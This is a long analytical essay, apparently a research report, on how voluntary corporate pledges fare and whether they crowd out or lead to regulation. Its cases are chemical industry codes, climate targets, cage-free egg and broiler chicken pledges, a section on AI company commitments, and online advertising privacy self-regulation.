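Other researchers have found the same kind of effect, which psychologists call *crowding out*. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports on a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some of them read about the importance of individual action on energy and waste before answering, and this reduced their support for climate policy in the agricultural sector. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues argue in *Costly Distractions* that attention is the scarce resource, so people thinking about individual behaviour have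 less of it for taxes and mandates.

A good deal of evidence also points the other way. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) looked for crowding out in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* and did not find it. In their first experiment, 303 people in Iran and 308 Australian students each rated ten climate policies. Some saw eight changes in individual behaviour and two government measures, others saw the reverse, and a third group saw five of each. In the second experiment, on more than 600 members of the Australian public, one group rated only individual measures, another only government ones, and a control group took a science quiz. Support for government policy was consistently high whatever people had seen.

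With roughly 100 people in each group of the first experiment and 200 in the second, Ghasemi and colleagues could have missed a small effect. The difference in what participants did may matter more. Werfel's respondents had to count their own good deeds, and participants in the nudge experiments could choose a cheaper policy, while Ghasemi and colleagues' participants only rated a list. Perhaps hearing about small solutions is harmless unless people believe that one is already solving the problem.

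Who pays for a policy may also matter. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, found that reflecting on one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy. It did so only in particular circumstances, including when the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals and not on industry. Campaigns against companies usually ask for rules whose costs seem to fall on industry, which would make crowding out less likely unless the company persuades people that they will pay through higher prices.

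The most direct conflict is between the experiments on voluntary environmental programmes and those of Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. In two studies, they examined how corporate adoption of practices such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs affects public support for laws requiring those practices. They found that an announced change can increase support for legislation, depending on a person's politics. One possible reason for the increase is that the announcement alerts people to a problem they had not thought about.

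Both results could be right, because the studies asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws mandating what companies had already begun to do, while Malhotra, Monin and Tomz asked about regulation stricter than the voluntary programme. A first commitment might therefore make it easier to pass a law that imposes the same obligation on every firm, but harder to pass one that requires more. The commitment would then grow in coverage and bindingness but not in strictness. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and political differences between the samples could also explain some of the difference between the results.

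Raimi (2022) concludes from the wider literature that crowding out is often small and not inevitable. That seems about right. The experiments are good evidence that a modest voluntary step can reduce demand for a law, especially if people think it has nearly solved the problem, but not that every small promise does.

If a law does follow, it might weaken people's own motives. Bauer and Reisch (2024) ran a large online trial in which shoppers faced either a carbon tax or an import tax. When the tax was announced but still set at zero, the carbon label reduced demand for high-carbon goods. Once shoppers had to pay, demand for those goods was higher under the carbon tax than under the import tax, and shoppers concerned about the climate accounted for the whole difference. They may have felt that paying the tax met their obligation. However, in a 2024 German experiment with 2,600 participants,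 Eßer (*Behavioral Effects of Carbon Pricing*) found that drawing attention to a carbon price on fuel strengthened people's own motivation on average. The evidence is too mixed to assume that a company will drop its voluntary efforts once a law addresses part of the same problem.

### Companies after they have signed

Statistics can show whether companies that sign a voluntary code behave better than companies that don't. The most studied case is Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association later required its members to adopt codes on health, safety and the environment. At first, no outside auditors checked whether members complied, and the association did not expel those that ignored the codes.

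*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members, using the same federal register of toxic releases as Maxwell and colleagues. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly, even though they tended to be dirtier than comparable firms to begin with and so should have had more easy cuts to make. Pollution fell across the industry, so the programme could easily have looked successful without this comparison.

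Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied the same question in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on plants from 1988 to 2001. They tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. Plants owned by members raised their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. Because no correction for self-selection is perfect, the exact figure is less certain than the conclusion that joining did not reduce pollution. Both studies cover the period before the trade association added independent certification, when nobody outside the industry was enforcing the code.

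Responsible Care is a good example of a pledge serving as cover, a particular risk when the pledge is industry-wide. When every large firm belongs, the worst performers share the reputation of the best, so a firm can benefit from the programme while leaving the expensive part to others.

Other self-regulation has worked better where a regulator was watching. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to look for their own violations and report them. These facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to follow through.

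The findings on inspections and threats are compatible, because frequent inspection in general is different from a threat aimed at getting one particular promise. A facility that signs because a regulator has threatened it may only want the threat to go away, whereas one that volunteers may already intend to improve, and regular inspections then stop it from slipping. The finding is therefore partly about which firms volunteer, and it doesn't show that removing every threat would make companies more honest.

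The finding about poor records is the most discouraging one for first commitments, because critics most want promises from the companies that have behaved worst, and those companies are the least likely to carry them out. The study also suggests that regulators can make voluntary promises more useful by inspecting companies before any new law passes. Nobody has the right to inspect how companies carry out many of the promises made in the technology industry, so Responsible Care in its early years is probably the closer comparison for those promises.

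### What became of corporate climate targets

None of this gives a *base rate*, the overall share of promises that companies keep. Emissions targets are a useful place to look for one because they usually specify a number and a year. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed up 1,041 firms that had set targets ending in 2020. The data came from CDP, an organisation that collects environmental information from companies, according to the working paper *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (2023).

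Of these firms, 88 missed their targets. For another 320, including Finland's national airline, Finnair, the target disappeared. Finnair's financial statements did not mention its 2020 target when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By then the company had set new targets of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045.

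That leaves 633 firms. If all of them met their targets, the share of firms that fulfilled their commitments depends heavily on how one treats the 320 whose targets disappeared.

| Treatment of the 320 vanished targets | Firms counted as meeting their target | Firms counted in total | Fulfilment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 | 721 | 88% |
| Count them all as broken | 633 | 1,041 | 61% |
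| Count them all as met | 953 | 1,041 | 92% |

The second row is probably closer to the truth than the third, because a company that has met a target has good reason to announce it. Some companies may have dropped a target for reasons other than failure, though, such as a merger or a change in how they measured emissions. A fair guess is that the true rate was above 61% but well below the 88% you would get by counting only the targets that were still visible.

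Even the 61% figure may overstate the success of these promises, because companies choose their own targets and can choose easy ones. The pandemic also cut travel and production in 2020, which will have helped some firms meet their targets. That makes Finnair's disappearance from the record more striking, since 2020 was the easiest year in decades for an airline to burn less fuel.

Only three of the 88 firms that missed their targets received media coverage for it. Jiang and colleagues found no significant stock market reaction to the failures, and no significant changes in the tone of media coverage, the firms' environmental ratings or shareholder proposals on the environment. Yet announcing the same targets years earlier had significantly improved the firms' media coverage and environmental ratings. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, the Harvard Law School Forum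 on Corporate Governance's summary of the research, adds that journalists were more likely to report an outcome when the firm disclosed it.

With only 88 failures, a small penalty would be hard to detect. Because so few people heard about the failures, the results also don't show what investors or customers would do if they knew. Still, a company in 2020 could gain the reputational benefit of a promise when it made it and expect very little trouble if it failed. Campaigners are changing that by keeping public lists of pledges and deadlines. Such lists exist for egg pledges, which is one reason to be careful about applying the climate figures to them.

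The climate and chemical industry findings are compatible because they measure different things. Most firms apparently met their climate targets, while members of Responsible Care did no better than non-members. A company can keep its promise and still do no more than its competitors if it promised something it was going to do anyway. The 61% figure therefore estimates how often companies keep a promise, not how much the promise changed. Measuring that change requires a comparison with companies or places that made no promise. Mendez and Peacock (2023) took this approach to egg pledges, using data from 44 countries over 13 years.

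A reasonable starting estimate for a new pledge with a number, a deadline and no outside enforcement is that slightly more than six in ten companies will meet it and up to three in ten will quietly drop it. The estimated chance of meeting the pledge should be lower for a company with a bad record and higher if inspectors visit regularly. It should also be lower if the pledge has no number or deadline, although none of these studies measures how much lower.

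There is no comparable base rate for growth. Finnair went from one target to two new ones, which reached as far as net zero, so a researcher comparing only the texts would record that the commitment became stricter. The texts would not show whether the airline had met the first target.

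## Cage-free egg pledges and the broader chicken pledges that followed

Egg pledges are unusually easy to track, even past their deadlines, because campaigners publish lists of them. Most of the world's laying hens live in *battery cages*, wire cages stacked in rows inside a barn. Each hen has less than half a square foot of space, too little to spread her wings. *Cage-free* hens walk around inside a building with litter, perches and nests, but they don't necessarily go outdoors. The *enriched cage*, common in the European Union, gives each hen more room, a perch and a nest but still confines her.

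To give up battery cages, a farmer has to build new barns or convert old ones, which takes several years. Industry analysts put the American cost at $30 to $40 a bird, according to *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023). In *Better for Animals*, a review of the evidence, Animal Charity Evaluators considers it highly likely that the change significantly improves hens' wellbeing, although more hens die in cage-free systems.

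### How a campaign worked

Campaigners mostly pressured the companies that buy eggs rather than the farms, because shoppers know McDonald's but not its suppliers. Large buyers also buy so many eggs that a single pledge could change how hens are housed on many farms. The four biggest American food retailers have increased their combined market share from 13% to 33% since 1990, according to Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025).

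Advocates wanted companies to promise publicly to buy only cage-free eggs by a particular year. Before launching a campaign, they tried to meet the company and describe their plans. Many companies agreed to go cage-free at that point, according to Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* (Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded many of the campaigns and so has an interest in their success.) Companies that refused faced street protests, online videos of caged hens and, in the hardest cases, letters from film stars such as Brad Pitt.

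Costco, a warehouse grocer, resisted making a cage-free pledge until December 2015, after a coalition had run newspaper advertisements and released undercover footage from its supply chain. Cage-free eggs made up 26% of its egg sales that year and 89% by September 2018.

Several of the big pledges grew out of smaller ones. Burger King and the pancake chain IHOP at first promised only that 2% to 5% of their eggs would be cage-free. Open Philanthropy believes that these pledges led suppliers to build some cage-free capacity, which made it easier to expand later. The caterers Sodexo and Aramark promised in 2012 and 2013 to buy cage-free shell eggs, but not cage-free liquid egg. In early 2015 both extended the promise to all egg products by 2020. These small increases in scope fit the theory that commitments grow when a company can reuse what it already has.

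McDonald's pledged in September 2015 to switch to cage-free eggs, and other fast-food chains followed within months. All 25 of the largest American grocers had pledged by the end of 2016. By then, pledges covered about 225 million hens, roughly 70% of the country's non-organic flock, compared with less than 5% before this wave of pledges.

The campaigns probably caused many of these pledges. Faunalytics describes a 2018 Founders Pledge study that found that large companies often announced a pledge right after campaigners targeted them, and that new pledges stopped when campaigning paused. Open Philanthropy concedes that much or all of the later success may have been inevitable once the first few companies had signed. However, Walmart and Kroger signed only after major campaigns against them, which would be surprising if joining had already become the norm.

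Campaigners were also lucky in their timing. American farmers lost more than 50 million birds in a bird flu outbreak that began in December 2014, and the price of ordinary eggs rose until cage-free ones cost little more. Šimčikas suggests in *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments?* that this made the pledges look sensible to retailers. When ordinary eggs became cheap again, many shoppers went back to them, and some farmers slowed or stopped their plans to go cage-free.

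### A national deal on larger cages

In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States, the leading campaign group, had been ready to accept much less. It made a deal with the United Egg Producers, the industry's trade association. The producers would stop defending battery cages, and both sides would ask Congress for a national law requiring enriched cages and labels showing how the hens had lived. Campaigning for state ballot measures stopped, and the Humane Society's work on companies turned largely to pigs.

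The pork and beef industries lobbied against the bill because they feared a national welfare law for hens would set a precedent for their own animals. Congress refused to pass it, and the deal ended in 2014. Within months, campaigners were asking companies to give up cages altogether.

The law could easily have kept the industry from moving beyond enriched cages, because farmers would have spent heavily on them and then had strong reason to resist replacing them. The law never passed, but the deal still held back the campaign against cages for about three years.

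Europe gives a rough idea of what would have happened next. A European Union law adopted in 1999 banned battery cages from 2012 but allowed enriched ones. Campaigners kept asking companies for cage-free pledges, and the cage-free share of Europe's flock rose from 42% to 64%. British farmers spent £400 million on enriched cages and were removing them only a few years later, Bollard reported in 2019, because the market for eggs from caged hens was collapsing. So the compromise law did not stop progress, but more than a third of Europe's hens are still in cages more than 25 years later. The European Commission missed its own 2023 deadline for proposing an end to cages, and campaigners were still waiting for the proposal in November 2026, according to Humane World for Animals' *EU delays on cage rules prolong hens’ suffering*.

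### How many companies kept their word

The Open Wing Alliance, a worldwide coalition of campaign groups, produced the first two figures below. The third comes from Chicken Watch, a database that campaigners maintain.

| Egg pledges counted | Date of the count | Fulfilment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Due by 2023 | April 2024 | 89% |
| Due by 2024 | July 2025 | 92% |
| Due by 2025 | February 2026 | 64% |

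The last row adds more than 1,000 pledges with a 2025 deadline, about 40% of all egg pledges, and most of those were late, so the fall to 64% does not mean that companies went back to cages. The alliance's figures imply that roughly 1,400 pledges were due by 2024 and 1,000 more in 2025. If companies had met 93% of the older pledges, as Chicken Watch indicates, that would be 1,302 of the 1,536 pledges that make up 64% of the total. They would then have met only 234 of the 1,000 pledges due in 2025, or 23%.

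That estimate is probably too harsh. A pledge counts as fulfilled only once the company has announced it, and many companies report once a year. The February count came two months after the end of 2025, while the latest companies in the July count had had seven months to report. The 64% should rise somewhat as reports come in, though it would have to rise a long way to reach 92%.

These rates also weight every company equally, so they overstate progress if the biggest egg users keep fewer of their promises. A reader pointed this out when Betts (2025) announced the 92% figure. Retailers accounted for 81% of the eggs covered by American pledges, and in 2019 the four biggest grocers were only 12% to 29% cage-free.

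In a hypothetical group of ten companies, nine restaurant chains each use the eggs of 1 million hens, and one grocer uses the eggs of 21 million. If the restaurants convert completely and the grocer gets a third of the way, 90% of the companies have kept their promise, but only 16 million of the 30 million hens, or 53%, are out of cages. Counting only the companies that finished also leaves out the 7 million hens the grocer did help, just as it would have left out Costco's progress at 89%.

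The share of American hens that are cage-free is a better measure. It rose from about 6% in 2015 to 46% a decade later. Other sources start from 10% or 13%, probably because they use a different year or include organic hens. By 2026 the share was nearly half, according to Sustainable Food Business' *Some major U.S. food manufacturers are quietly abandoning their cage-free commitments*. One researcher estimated that 75% of hens would need to be cage-free by 2025 for companies to meet all their pledges. By that deadline, the country had therefore achieved a little under 60% of the needed increase, some of it because of state laws.

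Companies that missed their pledges often blamed a lack of supply or demand. In a survey of 37 American egg producers, none expected the supply of cage-free eggs to fall short of demand in 2025 or 2026, although many expected brief shortages. Demand was weak partly because grocers charged so much. Bollard found in 2019 that shops were charging two to three times as much for cage-free eggs, which cost only about 36% more to produce.

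Some companies had also made their pledges conditional, which gave them a way out. Walmart's pledge was a goal "based on available supply, affordability and customer demand", and Walmart's own prices could help determine whether those conditions were met.

### The withdrawals of 2026

The Humane League's *Did These Companies Keep Their Promises?* (2026) reports that most American food manufacturers with an egg pledge kept it. Hershey met its pledge in 2022 and Campbell's in 2025. The campaigners criticise the three manufacturers that removed their policies (Land O'Lakes, HP Hood and Flowers Foods). Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods gave no public reason. The campaigners also criticise Ruiz Foods, which missed its 2025 deadline, does not report its progress and has never made clear what its policy covers.

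Customers are less likely to notice when a manufacturer drops a pledge than when a grocer does. A shopper can read "cage-free" on an egg carton but can't tell what kind of egg went into a packaged cake. That fits the theory that promises are weakest where outsiders can't see what companies do, although Hershey kept its pledge even though its customers can't see its eggs either. PepsiCo and Conagra made their pledges easier to meet by using fewer eggs, which critics who want fewer farmed hens should prefer to moving hens out of cages.

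The retreat goes beyond American manufacturers. The Humane League's *Tell Corporate Execs* accuses six global brands of abandoning their commitments, including the supermarket group Aldi Süd and the consumer goods company Unilever. Unilever was one of the first large companies to promise 100% cage-free eggs. According to LiveNews.co.nz, it has reached that target in Europe and North America but was at 7% in Asia and Oceania in 2023, the latest figure, and has said it will end the global commitment. It kept the promise in regions where other buyers had also pushed farmers to convert, but gave up where it would have had to build much of the supply itself.

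Marriott's record is harder to classify because the company broke one pledge and retreated from another, but has still moved most of the way to cage-free eggs. In 2013 it promised to go cage-free by 2015, and it missed the deadline without much comment. In 2018, after a single day of campaigning, it made a new promise for 2025. It has since quietly removed its pledge to reach 100%, according to Open Philanthropy. In 2025 cage-free eggs made up about 91% of egg spending at the American hotels it manages and 59% at those in Greater China. The Humane League won a similar second pledge from Hilton, so campaigners who are willing to start again can win a new pledge after a missed deadline.

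### Did the pledges themselves change anything?

Farmers might have given up many cages without any pledges. Mendez and Peacock tried to isolate the pledges' effect by using differences in when countries received them and how many they received. For 44 countries from 2006 to 2018, they collected data on the share of hens in cage-free housing, the number of pledges made so far, whether a law against cages was in force, and the number of birds that died in flu outbreaks.

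Their model mainly measures whether a country's cage-free share rose faster as its own pledges accumulated, so lasting differences between countries, such as how much shoppers care about hens, should not distort the result. It also adjusts for changes that affected every country in the same year. The model estimates a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the cage-free share for each additional pledge, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.06.

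In Canada, where food businesses made 16 new pledges in 2017, this would come to 0.56 points, or about 147,000 of the country's 26 million hens. For the 300 or so American pledges of 2015 to 2017, it would come to about 10 points. Karolina Sarek estimated in an earlier model of the American egg market that pledges accounted for 2 to 10 points between 2005 and 2018, so the new estimate is plausible but on the high side for the United States.

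Companies might also have pledged because their suppliers were already converting, which would reverse cause and effect. To check, Mendez and Peacock looked at the variation in pledges that pressure campaigns could explain, since campaigners rarely targeted egg farmers directly. They found no sign that reverse causation had biased the result.

The evidence comparing pledges with legislation is much weaker. In their preferred model, a law raised the cage-free share by only 0.04 points, but the confidence interval ran from about minus 6 to plus 6, so the true effect could be large in either direction. Two simpler, linear models gave nearly the opposite result, with the effect of a pledge falling to 0.014 points, which could be chance, and a law adding about 5 points. Mendez and Peacock have good reason to prefer their main model, because linear models ignore that a share must lie between 0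 and 100%. Still, the result depends so much on the choice of model that it warrants no more than the moderate confidence they place in it.

The data also give equal weight to a pledge from a giant grocer and one from a small restaurant chain, which probably makes the average effect look smaller. Leaving out egg prices could make it look larger. The data end in 2018, when most of the pledges still had years to run.

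### Did pledges lead to laws, or laws to pledges?

In the United States, a law came before the pledges. California's voters approved a measure against battery cages in 2008, and in 2010 the state extended the standard to all eggs sold there. Both rules took effect in January 2015, eight months before McDonald's pledged, so many egg farmers already had a reason to rebuild their henhouses. After the national bill failed in 2014, campaigners were free to concentrate on companies.

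Stricter laws followed the pledges. California's first measure was worded so vaguely that some farmers complied by installing enriched cages. In 2016 Massachusetts voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, and California passed a similar law, Proposition 12, in 2018. Washington, Oregon and Michigan followed in 2019. Ten states now ban cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens, and Ohio bans battery cages on new farms only.

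In the same year that the biggest grocers pledged, 77% of Massachusetts voters supported the ban, even though the theory of pre-emption predicts that demand for a law will fall after a whole industry takes a voluntary step. One likely reason is that the law required what companies had already promised. Dana and Nadler found that a corporate change can increase support for legislation in that situation. Campaigners also never treated the pledges as a substitute for a law. Šimčikas cites the campaigner Josh Balk, who says that corporate and legal bans reinforce each other. The sequence of events is consistent with this, but it can't prove that any one step caused the next.

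Farmers who have paid to convert may also want a law that raises their rivals' costs. The Humane League reports that 63% of farmers in one survey supported cage-free laws and none opposed them. But Faunalytics' *The Animal Agriculture Industry’s Perspective On Advocates & Cage-Free Reforms* found that the industry feared state laws more than any other campaign tactic. One industry writer warned that about a dozen such laws would "bring the industry to its knees". Agriculture groups have lobbied to make cages the national standard instead.

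Michigan's egg producers supported a compromise ban in 2009, then lobbied to delay it as its 2019 deadline approached. A law the state adopted in 2019 gave them until the end of 2024. By 2026, the head of the state's poultry association was saying that Michigan was fully cage-free and that egg costs had remained low.

Opponents have tried to overturn the laws in court and in Congress. In 2019 thirteen states were suing to strike down the bans in California and Massachusetts. The Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's challenge to Proposition 12, which also covers pigs, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Open Philanthropy reports that Nevada's governor later delayed the state's ban by 120 days, that Arizona's governor delayed her state's by seven years, and that the US agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, pressed Congress to override all state bans on selling eggs from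 caged hens.

No state has repealed its law, according to The Humane League, so the laws have proved harder to undo than the pledges. However, a single act of Congress could remove all the sales bans at once, a weakness the pledges don't have.

The new barns may be the hardest part to reverse. The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) notes that producers stopped reporting plans for new caged farms in 2021. But some American farmers have installed systems that can switch between caged and cage-free use, which suggests they did not fully trust their customers' promises.

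### A harder promise about chickens raised for meat

Campaigners have since asked food companies for a broader promise, the *Better Chicken Commitment*, which dates from 2016. It covers chickens raised for meat and requires more space for each bird, enriched housing, more humane slaughter, slower-growing breeds, and checks by an outside auditor.

If the egg pledges led companies to make progressively stronger commitments, the broader chicken pledges should show it. Hundreds of companies have signed this wider and stricter commitment, more than 350 of them with a 2026 deadline, but very little has followed in practice. Faunalytics reports that by February 2026 companies had met only 6% of the commitments due by 2025, and 76% of the companies with such deadlines had not published anything about their progress. Some of these companies may have made improvements, but one that had met all five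 requirements would have little reason to hide it.

The 6% figure also leaves out partial progress, because a company that meets four requirements counts as having failed. Many companies in Britain have given their chickens more space and better living conditions. The main obstacle is changing the breed. Modern meat chickens grow so fast that many develop painful leg problems, but slower-growing breeds need more feed, water and land, and each farm produces less meat.

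Meeting the whole commitment adds 6% to 22% to the cost of each chicken, while American egg producers estimate that cage-free housing adds 8% to 19% or more to their costs. The percentages are too similar to explain such different results. For most restaurants and manufacturers, though, eggs are one ingredient among many, whereas a fried chicken chain would pay the higher price on its main product. Changing the breed also involves the companies that breed the birds, so a restaurant can't do it just by switching to another farm.

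The commitment was also less well defined at first. A former campaigner at The Humane League recalled, in a comment on the essay *Corporate campaigns work*, that animal groups did not know which breeds were best when they started asking companies to change breeds. They got companies to promise to use whatever breeds a certifier approved after further research. This let campaigners collect signatures early, but companies signed before they could know what the promise would cost.

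An earlier chicken pledge had already failed. In 2010 the British supermarket Sainsbury's promised higher welfare for all its own-brand fresh chicken within five years, and won an award from a campaign group. Eight years later, less than 20% of the chicken it sold met the standard, and it abandoned the promise. Campaigners protested for a while but apparently got no new commitment. The requirement for outside audits is partly a response to such failures.

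In the Netherlands, by contrast, the whole chicken industry meets a standard called Beter Leven, which goes beyond the Better Chicken Commitment, according to Faunalytics. Campaigners had put pressure on the industry there too. But research that Mendez and Peacock cite attributes the "rapid and complete change" to a decision in 2012 by several large retailers to stop selling conventional chicken, and to the entire supply chain's willingness to change. A supermarket that acts alone risks losing customers to competitors with cheaper chicken. That risk is much smaller when several large supermarkets change together, and farmers then know they can sell the more expensive birds.

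Egg pledges have led more easily to similar promises. A Humane League employee who works with food companies wrote in a discussion titled *Cage free in the US* that an egg pledge is sometimes a company's first concrete animal welfare policy, and that it helps staff who want to go further. The French retailer Carrefour, for example, extended cage-free housing from hens to quail. But this is another housing change, for a much less important product, so it is weak evidence about whether companies will accept a change of breed.

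### Would the same approach work on AI companies?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, thinks AI campaigners should learn from the egg pledges. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large stake in how people judge voluntary action by AI companies. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he agrees that the risk from AI can't become low without government rules, but argues that campaigners can change companies far more easily than laws. He says a food company might give in to ten protesters because the change they want is cheap and still helps animals. He calls the egg campaigns the most successful programme Open Philanthropy has funded, even though he guesses that about half the companies, perhaps more, have kept their pledges.

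He wants people to find measures that make AI safer without causing a company to lose the race. He thinks working out what to ask for may be most of the job, as it was when animal advocates developed their standards for hens and chickens. He expects AI companies to resist protests better than food companies do, so he puts more hope in press coverage that affects how employees and recruits see a company.

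The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the worst AI company may determine the outcome. When Costco gives up caged eggs, its hens benefit whatever Walmart does. But a reckless AI company could build a dangerous system that its careful rivals can't stop, and someone planning a biological attack could look for the model with the weakest safeguards. On this view, one company that broke its promise for even a few months could undo what the others had achieved.

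How serious this is depends on the kind of danger. Suppose ten companies each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster through their own carelessness, and nine of them halve that chance. The probability of at least one disaster falls from about 18% to about 10.5%, nearly as low as if all ten had acted. But if the danger comes from attackers who can choose any model, the care taken by nine companies may achieve almost nothing if the tenth company's model is just as useful to the attackers. Karnofsky replied to Wiblin that companies can copy cheap measures from one another, and that a world in which only the leading companies are careful could still be much safer than one in which nobody is. His argument is stronger for accidents than for misuse.

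The former Humane League campaigner worried instead, in the comment on *Corporate campaigns work*, that falling behind in AI could cost a company so much that hardly any campaign could make refusing its demands more expensive than agreeing to them. Google had more than 90% of the search market, yet it went into a "code red" when Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing.

The campaigner later became less sure of this argument, because the same race also makes a campaign more damaging to its target. If losing a few months could be disastrous, so could losing key staff or a major customer. Both losses grow with the stakes, and it isn't obvious which grows faster. A more practical concern was that nobody had yet defined the AI equivalent of a cage-free egg. Companies like to make vague promises, and campaigners can't enforce them without a defined standard.

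The egg pledges are therefore a reasonable model for AI measures with a known, modest cost, such as publishing safety test results, but a poor one for expensive promises such as a pause in training, where the cost depends on what rivals do. The Better Chicken Commitment is closer to those expensive promises, and its record suggests that many companies will sign them but few will keep them unless the main competitors act together, as the Dutch supermarkets did.

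## Privacy promises: advertising opt-outs, Do Not Track and privacy policies

Campaigners can't easily check whether an advertising company has stopped tracking someone who asked it to. Privacy promises have therefore depended heavily on whether anyone could inspect and punish the companies that made them. These promises have mattered most in the United States, which has never had a general federal law on what companies may do with consumers' data.

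### An opt-out offered under threat of a law

By the late 1990s, companies such as DoubleClick were placing advertisements on many unrelated websites. They used *cookies*, small files stored in a visitor's browser, to recognise that person across sites and build a profile of their interests. Few visitors knew about this. In November 1999, at a workshop of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, the leading networks announced that they would regulate themselves through the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI). They wanted to avoid new federal rules, according to *Privacy Standards Emerge for Online Profiling*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale.

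The NAI published its principles in July 2000. Members would let people opt out of profiling, and would ask permission before attaching a name to browsing data they had already collected anonymously. An outside organisation would check that they complied.

That month, the FTC's report to Congress, *Online Profiling* (2000), called the principles "a solid self-regulatory scheme" and noted that members made up more than 90% of the industry. It still asked for a law, because the principles could not bind the rest of the industry, newcomers or companies that left. The FTC expected that following the principles would probably be enough to comply with such a law. One commissioner, Orson Swindle, dissented because he feared that recommending a law would give companies a reason to stop regulating themselves.

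The FTC dropped its request in October 2001. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, its new chairman, Timothy Muris (2001), said that broad privacy laws were very hard to write and that a recent banking law had produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". He also saw little sense in regulating data collection online but not offline, and wanted better evidence on costs. He promised to spend 50% more on enforcing existing laws. CBS News quoted him as wanting at least a "pause" before any new laws.

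Muris never mentioned the NAI in the speech, so it is weak evidence that the NAI's opt-out stopped the law. He did praise companies for posting privacy policies, which only 2% of websites had in 1998 and 62% had two years later. According to Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*, privacy groups and some of his fellow commissioners objected that the lack of a law would hurt the companies that already respected privacy. The same reasoning leads a company to want a law that raises its rivals' costs.

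The NAI soon shrank. In *The Network Advertising Initiative*, a critical review for the advocacy group World Privacy Forum, Dixon (2007) used archived web pages to count 12 members in November 2000, five a year later, and two in 2002 and 2003. Dixon blames the loss of outside pressure, but most of the fall came before Muris's speech or within weeks of it, while the dot-com crash was closing and merging advertising companies. Pressure better explains what happened in 2007, when several companies joined or said they would after the FTC scheduled a new workshop. Even then, one industry expert estimated that only about ten of at least 50 companies in the business were full members.

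The opt-out worked badly for the people who found it. They had to accept a special cookie from each member, and if they later cleared their cookies, as about 30% of people did, they cancelled the opt-out without knowing it. In Dixon's tests, the failure rate exceeded 50% on some ordinary computers, though the results varied too much for an overall figure. The NAI estimated that its opt-out page had about a million visits in 2006, but it did not estimate how many visitors succeeded in opting out. Companies could also track people with newer kinds of file that the principles did not cover.

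Outside checks faded as well. TRUSTe, which handled complaints, reported 30 complaints in March 2002, all about opt-out cookies. From 2003 it published only the complaints it had resolved, and from September 2006 it published nothing about the NAI. In 2005 TRUSTe was also an associate member of the NAI, a category that did not have to follow the principles. Dixon found no public sign of the random audits the NAI had promised.

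The NAI updated its principles in late 2008 and extended them to other tracking technologies, but the FTC remained unconvinced. CDT's *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur*, a commentary by a digital rights group, quotes a commissioner, Jon Leibowitz, warning in 2009 that this could be the industry's "last clear chance". Trade associations responded with a larger programme, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), whose small icon on advertisements linked to an opt-out page.

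Compliance remained patchy. *AdChoices Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements*, a study from about 2011, found that most breaches involved missing labels on advertisements. More seriously, a Stanford study the same year showed eight NAI members tracking people who had opted out, despite having promised not to, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog (2011). Still, the scheme had improved enough that Dixon called its 2013 code "remarkable", according to the encyclopedia article *Network Advertising Initiative*.

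### The fight over Do Not Track

Do Not Track was meant to replace the many opt-out cookies with a single browser setting. When a browser requests a web page or an advertisement on it, it also sends a few lines of information called headers. With the setting on, these include "DNT: 1", which means that the user prefers not to be tracked. The header doesn't block anything. Each company that receives it decides how to respond, and the final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, eds., 2019), does not oblige anyone to comply.

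Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari could send the Do Not Track signal by spring 2011. That September the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a group of browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates to work out how companies should respond to it.

In February 2012 the Obama administration announced that the advertising industry had agreed to act on the Do Not Track signal. According to the White House's *We Can't Wait*, companies that delivered nearly 90% of behavioural advertisements, including Google, Yahoo!, Microsoft and AOL, would comply when consumers chose to control tracking. The FTC could enforce the commitment against companies that made it. The administration also planned to work with Congress on a privacy law.

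The alliance promised less in the industry's own announcement that day than the White House release suggested. In ANA's *White House, DOC AND FTC Commend DAA’S Self-Regulatory Program to Protect Consumers* (2012), it said it would "immediately begin work to recognize browser-based choices" under its own principles. It gave no deadline and did not mention Do Not Track. The companies had committed mainly to more work, though a reader of the White House release could reasonably have thought the matter was settled.

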